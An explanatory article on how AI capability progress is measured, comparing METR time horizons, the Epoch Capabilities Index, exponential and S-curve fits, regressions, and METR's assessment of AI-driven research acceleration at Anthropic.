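# The Path of AI Capability Progress: Steady Gains, Exponential Growth, Plateaus and Regressions

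## What it means for AI progress to be steady, exponential or interrupted

AI capability progress is the change over time in what artificial intelligence systems can do. Researchers disagree about whether progress in language models, which produce text, and multimodal models, which also handle images or sound, is steady, exponential, or interrupted by plateaus and declines. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they measure different things or plot the same measurements on different scales.

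### How developers build and test a model

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large corpus. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools. They measure pretraining by log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. This is the average of −log *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

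The architecture is the neural network's structure. A recurrent network works through a sequence step by step, a convolutional network slides small filters along its input, and a transformer relates the positions in a passage directly to one another. The training recipe is everything else that shapes a model in training: the data, the size of the model relative to the data, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights), the schedule and the duration.

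A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For anything longer than a quiz question, a model also needs a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, memory and tools. Harnesses differ a good deal, so a score reflects both the model and its harness. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) ran most of its models in a simple harness that executed one command at a time. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with tools, so the paper used a different harness for it, in which the model drafts a plan, proposes six commands and rates each one twice before the software runs the highest-rated one.

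Kwa and West wrote that paper at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and it introduced one of the two measures that dominate the debate. The 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR pays professionals to do timed software tasks, runs the model several times on each task, fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are several times faster than humans on tasks they complete.

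The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model. Better scores on harder benchmarks give a model a higher ECI, and Epoch infers how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models tested on several of them.

### Three hypotheses and what would count against them

The steady-gains hypothesis is that AI capability never falls. A regression is a real loss of performance on some task, either between an older and a newer model or in one service over time. A single well-documented regression refutes the strict form of the hypothesis. A looser form, which is probably what most people mean, is harder to refute because it allows for losses on isolated tasks and claims only that broad averages do not fall.

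Under the exponential hypothesis, capability multiplies by the same factor in every equal span of time, so the doubling time stays constant. Doubling times that keep lengthening are evidence against it, and so are doubling times that keep shrinking, since growth is then faster than exponential. An S-curve (also called a sigmoid or logistic curve) starts with near-exponential growth, passes an inflection point and flattens towards a ceiling, so before the inflection it looks like an exponential. Kwa and colleagues saw no levelling off in their own data, but they thought it essentially impossible to predict from such data when or whether a plateau would come.

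The interruption hypothesis is that dips and plateaus break up the rise in AI capability. A plateau is a period in which a stated measure stays nearly flat although effort continues. The hypothesis would be less likely if careful comparisons across many changes of architecture and training recipe found no loss larger than noise, and no plateau except where scores were already near the measure's maximum.

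Interrupted progress has two readings, which call for different evidence. On the slow-start reading, engineers replace a mature architecture with a new one that is worse at first and better later. The new architecture then has lower public scores on existing tests at the time of the switch. Records of new architectures that already matched the old ones when developers adopted them would be evidence against this reading.

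On the hindsight reading, the old architecture or recipe already contains a hidden loss, which is a loss of performance that results from a training or design choice and that ordinary scores did not show at the time. Nobody notices it because competing models share it, and it becomes visible only when a better design offers a comparison. A model can beat all its predecessors and still do worse than a better recipe would have allowed with the same amount of computing. Sometimes performance also falls from an earlier level, as when a training choice erodes a skill that nobody happens to be testing. In either case, researchers cannot tell from the published scores of the period whether there is a hidden loss. To find out, they have to vary the suspect choice and train again.

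More than one of the three hypotheses can be true at once. An exponential trend can continue despite individual regressions, and a capability can decline unnoticed while every published number goes up. Only the steady-gains and interruption hypotheses contradict each other, and only if both refer to the same data series.

### Four things that can rise or fall

The frontier series is the best score that any model has achieved up to each date. If *x*(*s*) is the score of the model released at time *s*, the value of the series at time *t* is the maximum of *x*(*s*) over all *s* ≤ *t*. Because this is a running maximum, it cannot fall. If every laboratory released worse models for two years, the series would stay flat. It can therefore give evidence about growth rates and plateaus, but the fact that it never falls is not evidence of steady gains.

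The release series lists the scores of successive models in order of release, so it can fall. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimates 14 models on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, gives OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, a horizon of 121 minutes (95% confidence interval 74 to 201). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released the following month, has a horizon of 101 minutes (58 to 170), and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, has one of 214 minutes (117 to 480). The release series therefore falls from 121 to 101 and then rises to 214, while the frontier series, which records the highest score so far, stays at 121 before rising to 214.

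The fall from 121 to 101 is poor evidence of a regression. Claude Opus 4 comes from a different developer than OpenAI's models, so the fall does not mean that any developer's model got worse than its predecessor. The intervals also overlap widely, though overlap alone does not settle the matter. METR gives all models largely the same tasks, and a task that happens to be unusually hard lowers all their results together, so comparisons between models are slightly more precise than the separate intervals suggest. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimated the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction and saw little sense in caring whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above the previous best.

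The gap here is 17%, and a change of harness alone can produce one of that size. When METR moved from its own evaluation software to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran o3 on the old tasks in both. The horizon went from 94 minutes to 78, also a drop of 17%, with no change to the model. (On the new tasks the two systems gave 116 and 119 minutes, so the effect is not even stable.)

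METR's older suite covered more models from 2025 and has more ups and downs:

| Model | Released in 2025 | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February | 56 | 56 |
| o3 | April | 94 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 86 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May | 75 | 94 |
| Grok 4 | July | 109 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | 114 | 114 |
| GPT-5 | August | 138 | 138 |
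| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 122 | 138 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 173 | 173 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 289 | 289 |

The drops appear where one developer's release follows another's. Among OpenAI's models and among Anthropic's, the numbers only rise, except for Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller of two models that Anthropic released on the same day. But scores can also fall between one developer's releases. On HCAST, the part of METR's suite with tasks of one minute to 30 hours, Kwa and colleagues measured an average success rate of 30% for OpenAI's GPT-4 of November 2023 and 23% for the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024. On tasks of a few seconds, the later model scored slightly higher, at 100% against 97%. The paper's breakdown gives no uncertainty interval for the difference, so the HCAST drop is only a possible regression.

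The choice of which models to include also reduces the number of declines in published records. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, leaving out the others partly because some were far from the frontier when released and so unlikely to affect the trend. This is sensible for estimating the frontier trend, but it removes many of the models most likely to show a regression.

The performance of a single service over time is different from progress across model releases. A company can swap the model, edit its standing instructions or change the software that runs it without renaming the product. Users may then see a decline that doesn't appear in any release series, because no new model came out, or they may blame the model for a fault elsewhere.

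A model can regress on some problems even as its average score rises. Suppose an old model solves 60 of 100 problems and its successor solves 70. The successor may have solved 18 that the old model missed and missed 8 that the old model solved. For anyone whose work resembles those 8, the new model is a regression, though both averages are correct. This is one reason why average accuracy reveals little about where a model fails, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues.

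Noise is worst at the level of individual items. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If a model solves a task half the time and is run on it twice, there is a one in four chance that the first run succeeds and the second fails, which looks exactly like a lost ability. A claim of item-level regression therefore requires at least repeated runs on identical items in the same harness.

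### Why "exponential" depends on the scale

Over the same period, ECI has risen almost linearly and METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, but the two trends are nearly equivalent. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. When it launched the index, Epoch AI observed that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one about every 130 days. METR's own estimate on its newer suite is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of the horizon so that both measures are on roughly linear scales. The ECI trend is linear only over limited periods, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places an acceleration at April 2024.

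So the exponential comes partly from the choice of minutes as the unit. Kwa and colleagues model the probability that an agent succeeds at a task as

σ( β · (log *h* − log *t*) ),

where *t* is the time the task takes people, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, β sets how sharply success falls off with length, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. What the equation treats as ability is log *h*. If that quantity rises along a straight line, *h* itself grows exponentially.

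The scale assumes that the time a task takes a human is a fair measure of its difficulty. Minutes have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one task takes twice as long as another. But the number of minutes depends on who does the task. On a handful of issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Such a factor changes the doubling time if it varies with task length, but a constant factor only shifts the whole curve. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024 models. They suspected that the benchmark's annotators had underestimated how long the easiest issues take.

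Minutes also may not be the right measure of capability. On METR's newer suite, the horizon rose from 101 minutes for Claude Opus 4 to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. In minutes, that gain is more than twice as large as all the progress from the beginning of the field to Claude Opus 4. But it is fewer than two doublings, while progress from GPT-2, which had a two-second horizon in 2019, to Claude Opus 4 took between eleven and twelve. If the time people need multiplies with each equal step in difficulty, which seems plausible for much skilled work, doublings better show how much more able a model has become. Minutes may matter more to an employer who pays by the hour.

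ECI rests on different assumptions. Epoch treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as σ( α · (*C* − *D*) ), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the benchmark's curve, and estimates all three jointly from the scores. The size of a step in *C* depends on the choice of a logistic curve. Another S-shaped curve would keep roughly the same ranking but space the models somewhat differently. Because Epoch estimates difficulty from the models' own results, adding a new model or benchmark can shift the values of old ones. METR's method avoids this by basing difficulty on how long tasks take humans, so one model's horizon doesn't depend on other models' results.

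In theory, Epoch AI says, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the index. But the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which looks like a gain of 15%. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50, the same gain would look like 67%. Percentage growth in ECI is therefore meaningless, and we can't calculate a doubling time from it. A change in the slope of ECI is still meaningful, assuming the model behind the index is right.

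Unlike the two indices, a plain benchmark score cannot exceed 100%. If ability starts three units below the difficulty of a benchmark with α = 1 and rises by one unit a year, the logistic formula gives yearly scores of 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95%. The yearly gains are 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points. These gains grow and then shrink, although ability rises at a constant rate. Because steady progress also flattens the score near the cap, such flattening is not evidence of a plateau in ability. Broken tasks lower the cap further. If 2% of the questions have faulty answers, even a perfect model may stop at 98%.

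Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, which is why it combines many of them. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in designing them. Questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while the same number of questions spread over a wide range measures every part of it noisily.

Scales without a formal maximum still have a practical limit. METR's newer suite has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. A model far beyond that point may score about the same as one just past it, so a plateau there could reflect the limits of the tasks rather than stalled progress.

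## Measured trends in the best models since 2019

By METR's measure, the length of tasks that the best language models can complete rose from two seconds in 2019 to at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. It barely rose for about a year after GPT-4, then grew faster than before. It is harder to say whether growth is still accelerating, partly because METR has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models and partly because some of the fastest reported progress is in unreleased models.

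### From pass rates to a time horizon

No single benchmark has questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for a recent model, so METR pooled three sets of tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the easiest set as 66 single-step software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest as RE-Bench, a set of problems on which most human experts make progress when given eight hours. HCAST covers the range between them. The three sets don't share a scoring scale, so METR puts them on one scale using the time people take to complete each task.

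METR fits the success curve, σ( β · (log *h* − log *t*) ), by finding the values of *h* and β that make a model's recorded successes and failures most probable. To calculate the confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples tasks and runs at random from its data, refits the curve each time, and takes the range that contains 95% of the results.

The curve is useful only if the time a task takes humans predicts whether AI agents succeed at it, and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that it does so strongly. METR attributes this to agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge any single step needs.

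The fitted curve also gives a horizon for any other success rate *p*:

*h* · ( (1 − *p*) / *p* )^(1/β)

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's time horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.58 (with natural logarithms). The model should then succeed on about 92% of four-minute tasks, 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a model with a horizon of nearly five hours can still fail a good many twenty-minute tasks.

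### The record from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Date | Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds | under 1 second |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| November 2023 | GPT-4, later version | 4 minutes | 34 seconds |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 4 minutes | 29 seconds |
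| April 2025 | o3 | 121 minutes (74 to 201) | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 214 minutes (117 to 480) | |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 27 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours, later about 12 | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours |

The values up to GPT-3.5 come from METR's older suite, as does the 80% value for Opus 4.5. The 80% value for Mythos Preview comes from Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which takes it from METR's chart.

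Opus 4.6 has two values because METR corrected its modelling in March 2026, which lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. The table's figures for o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate the correction. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or less than six weeks of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The sampling error is much larger. On the older suite, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, more than four times the estimate. METR attributed this to having too little test data at that length.

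METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The table is enough for a rough estimate. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon doubled about seven times in four years, or once every seven months. It then did not rise for a year, at least among the models METR re-estimated. From Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, it doubled seven and a half times in 23 months, or about once every three months, if Opus 4.6's horizon is taken as 12 hours.

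That flat year fits the definition of a plateau, since developers were still trying to improve their models. It also explains much of the disagreement about the current pace. Starting the trend line at GPT-4 instead of Claude 3 Opus spreads the same seven and a half doublings over 35 months, or nearly five months per doubling. METR's own estimate of the doubling time is also longer with an earlier start, at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate.

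For a while the 80% horizon seemed to be growing more slowly than the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 raised the 50% record a long way, but The Decoder noted that its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Readers discussing *METR Time Horizons* also saw in METR's chart that the 80% series had returned to its earlier slope after o3, and one of them reported that some METR staff suspected noise in the recent 50% values. Mythos Preview weakens the evidence for this difference. Its 80% horizon of four hours implies a doubling about every four months over the three years from GPT-4, slightly faster than the 50% series if we take 16 hours as Mythos Preview's 50% horizon.

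### The Epoch index and computer use

The best score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) has risen more evenly. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 about 142 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by nearly 25 in the next 21, which is about 50% faster. There is little sign of a further change within the later period. From GPT-5 to Astra, the best score rose 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole period since September 2024.

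METR's tasks are almost all text and code, whereas OSWorld tests models that work from images. The model sees screenshots of a desktop computer and has to complete office and web tasks with mouse and keyboard. When Xie and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2024, the best model completed 12% of the tasks and people completed 72%. Anthropic reported 42% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, then 73% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These later scores are the developer's own results, and the benchmark's maintainers revised the tasks during this period. The steepest gains also fall in the middle of the percentage scale, where scores rise fastest even when underlying progress is steady. The OSWorld results therefore confirm large gains in computer use but provide little evidence about whether progress is accelerating.

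### Epoch's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration more formally by comparing how well eight curves predict data not used to fit them. It applied the curves to four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code.

The slowest-growing of the eight candidates was a single straight line. The next was a pair of independent lines, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for all others. The other six were a line that could bend once, a line with a slowly growing slope, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Because the horizon enters as a logarithm, the exponential candidate means that the horizon's doubling time keeps shrinking.

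A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch used expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error in predicting the later data, then added one observation and repeated this to the end of the series. Epoch had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on their errors up to six months ahead. It then dropped single observations, or blocks of them, to see whether the best-performing curve changed.

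Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a new record, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two included a value for every day, because a developer that releases models more often can otherwise appear to progress faster. Epoch reached the same broad conclusions with all four versions.

On ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well on each single measure, and Epoch says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

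That leaves open whether the acceleration will continue. Two straight lines on a logarithmic scale describe a single switch to faster exponential growth, with a constant doubling time afterwards, while a hyperbola or a double exponential describes growth that keeps accelerating. A short data series can't distinguish these well. The two-line fit also benefits from hindsight, because nobody in early 2024 could have fitted a line to reasoning models that did not exist yet. Its success shows that the trend changed once, and the next change may be just as hard to foresee.

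The test also does not establish that reasoning caused the speed-up, because within the same few months developers began to use more computing power on each answer and much more reinforcement learning in post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Later evidence also points to post-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, notes that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

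Of the four measures, only WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration; a single straight line fitted its scores best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained for such conditions. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real acceleration. The other three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The acceleration Epoch found may therefore not extend to work that is harder to grade.

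### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Epoch's test used public results and ended in April 2026. The most detailed evidence since then about a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

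METR judged that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This judgement draws partly on an estimate from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

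The interval covers statistical error but not the choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the frontier. The released models fit that view fairly well, since the best ECI score has risen only slightly faster since GPT-5 than before it.

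But the public record lacks the models that matter most here. The Indian Express lists three that Anthropic has not released, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. Discussing the report on his site thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the internal models rule out that reading. They make it less likely, though they cover only a few months and nobody outside the company can test them.

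METR also noted that its estimate could be too high, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and because the rate from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report a related worry that the speed-up does not extend to "messy" tasks, whose goals are harder to define. The doubling also assumes that AECI points are the same size along the whole scale, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. If he is right, the factor of 1.9 applies to the index, and how far it also applies to ability is a matter of judgement.

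METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, which roughly matches AI supplying four fifths of the increase from 1 to 1.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It is less sure about late 2025, when factors other than AI probably played a large part. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarises, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their result need not contradict METR's, because a company can spend more on things other than training runs, but it makes the 80% estimate seem less reliable.

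In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model gave much larger estimates, saying on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered with little thought and individual productivity differs from the company's overall pace. Human researchers still direct most of the work and use the models as assistants.

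Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say only that Anthropic had removed evidence and which conclusions depended on it. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He defended them by saying that an account of what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. METR's access and independence make the report more credible than a company's own claim, but readers have to trust METR's account of what caused the speed-up.

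The estimate matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

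### Horizons on real research work

For the strongest models, indices have partly replaced measured horizons. METR has only a lower bound for Mythos Preview, and it did not consider the figures it published for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 robust. Others have converted index scores into horizons instead. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used AECI to estimate that the most capable models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the earlier relation between AECI and measured horizons still holds in a range where METR can no longer check it. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

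Besides the shortage of long tasks, Naam objects that benchmarks built from tasks a computer can grade overstate what models do in ordinary work, and that the gap is growing. In September 2026 OpenAI published month-by-month success rates of its agents on internal research tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model, and OpenAI published an update in November. Naam uses these data to calculate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

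Horizons converted from ECI are roughly six hours for Google's model and nine hours for OpenAI's, which are 41 and 33 times the companies' own figures. Part of that gap comes from whose working time is counted. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the code, and an expert who knows it can be as much as ten times faster, as Naam himself says. If the companies' times are closer to an expert's, dividing the converted horizons by ten leaves them three or four times as long as the companies' figures. The six- and nine-hour horizons are also extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon METR has recorded is four hours, for Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure, although Mythos Preview is older than OpenAI's model.

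The growth rate matters more, because a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, gives a more favourable picture. From March to October, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

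Both accounts can be true of the same agents. If success falls with task length along METR's logistic curve, and the two groups of tasks are placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale), the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every four to six months, close to METR's rate. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success fell less steeply with length in October than in March. This second result is fragile because it extrapolates to tasks much shorter than those measured, and rounding in the published percentages could erase the rise or more than double it. Still, it suggests that agents have improved quickly at long tasks they sometimes complete but slowly at short ones they should complete almost every time, which are the tasks that matter most to an employer who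 wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

Real work is also hard for agents for reasons besides length. OpenAI reported that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing the code that serves models to users.

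## Exponential and S-shaped curves fitted to the same data

METR's time horizons since 2019 fit an exponential curve well. An S-curve would fit them about as well if its ceiling were far above today's values, so a good fit alone cannot show which curve the horizons follow.

### Why early data reveal little about the ceiling

Exponential growth has the formula

*y*(*t*) = *C* · e^(*kt*)

where *C* is the value at time zero and *k* is the growth rate. The most common S-curve, the logistic curve, has the formula

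*y*(*t*) = *L* / ( 1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)) )

where *L* is the ceiling and *t*₀ is the date of the inflection point, when the curve has reached exactly half of *L*. Its growth rate at any moment is *k* · (1 − *y*/*L*). While *y* is small compared with *L*, the bracket is almost 1. An exponential then approximates the logistic curve well, as *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) notes for growing populations.

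Two such curves separate slowly if they start out together. When the exponential reaches a tenth of *L*, the logistic curve is only 9% below it. With a doubling time of seven months, the exponential takes almost two more years to reach *L*. By then the logistic curve is at its inflection point and half as high as the exponential. That twofold gap is about as large as METR's usual error for a single model, but data on several models would reveal the bend somewhat sooner.

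*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) traces the difficulty to the damping term, the part of the formula that slows growth. Early data help estimate the growth rate but provide almost no information about the damping, and after the inflection point the reverse is true. Three exact values would determine a logistic curve, but only if we already knew that growth was logistic. The damping could also set in abruptly. Sandberg and colleagues construct curves that are pure exponentials until they reach half their ceiling. Two such curves with different ceilings can be identical until the one with the lower ceiling reaches half of it, so even unlimited error-free data from before that point could not distinguish them.

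Forecasters who fit a logistic curve anyway tend to get an inflection point close to the present and a ceiling of about twice the current value. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it unfolded, the estimated inflection point kept moving with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. A real forecast from July 2020 put total COVID-19 infections worldwide at 14 million, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think damping sets in early.

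The problem is easier when the ceiling is known, as it is for benchmarks scored in percent. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises four charts in which Ethan Mollick, a management professor at Wharton, fitted exponentials to such scores. On GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, the fitted curve was too high for all eight of the latest models, and errors in the same direction are a sign of a poor fit. On GDPval, which compares models with professionals on work tasks, the exponential was at 87% in early March 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% in late April.

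This rules out lasting exponential growth in the percentages. Steady progress also produces an S-curve in percent, so the charts alone don't support the essay's further claim that AI itself is improving more slowly. Time horizons have no such known ceiling, which makes them a better place to look for a slowdown but harder to fit a curve to.

### A sigmoid with a ceiling near 200 minutes

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models that had been state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The horizons came from METR's older suite of 170 tasks. METR had reported that an S-curve fitted to its data would not reach its inflection point until far in the future. Ge and colleagues found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

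They also compared several curves by mean squared error, the average squared difference between a curve and the measured horizons. Three of the curves belong to the two-component model described below.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root, in minutes | What the fitting optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 | Horizons in minutes |
| Two components, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 | Successes and failures on tasks |
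| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 | Logarithm of the horizons |
| Two components, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 | Successes and failures on tasks |
| Two components, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 | Successes and failures on tasks |

The sigmoid's seemingly large lead is weak evidence because Ge and colleagues measured all the errors in-sample, on the same models they had used to fit the curves. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, one more than METR's exponential.

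Measuring the error in minutes matters even more. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of two is wrong by a factor of ten, but this adds less than 0.01 to the mean squared error. A 20% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes, adds about 80. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the 2025 models. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model, so its fit did not minimize the error shown in the table.

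The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. A model with two exponential components becomes a single exponential, like METR's, as the weight of one component approaches zero. It should therefore be able to match METR's curve at least approximately, but its error is eight times as large. The cause must be how Ge and colleagues fitted the model, not the shapes it can produce. They say the comparison is not fair because the curves were fitted to optimise different things.

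A better test is to compare the sigmoid with AI models that Ge and colleagues did not use. On the older suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July, so the curve passes through roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling is roughly 200 minutes.

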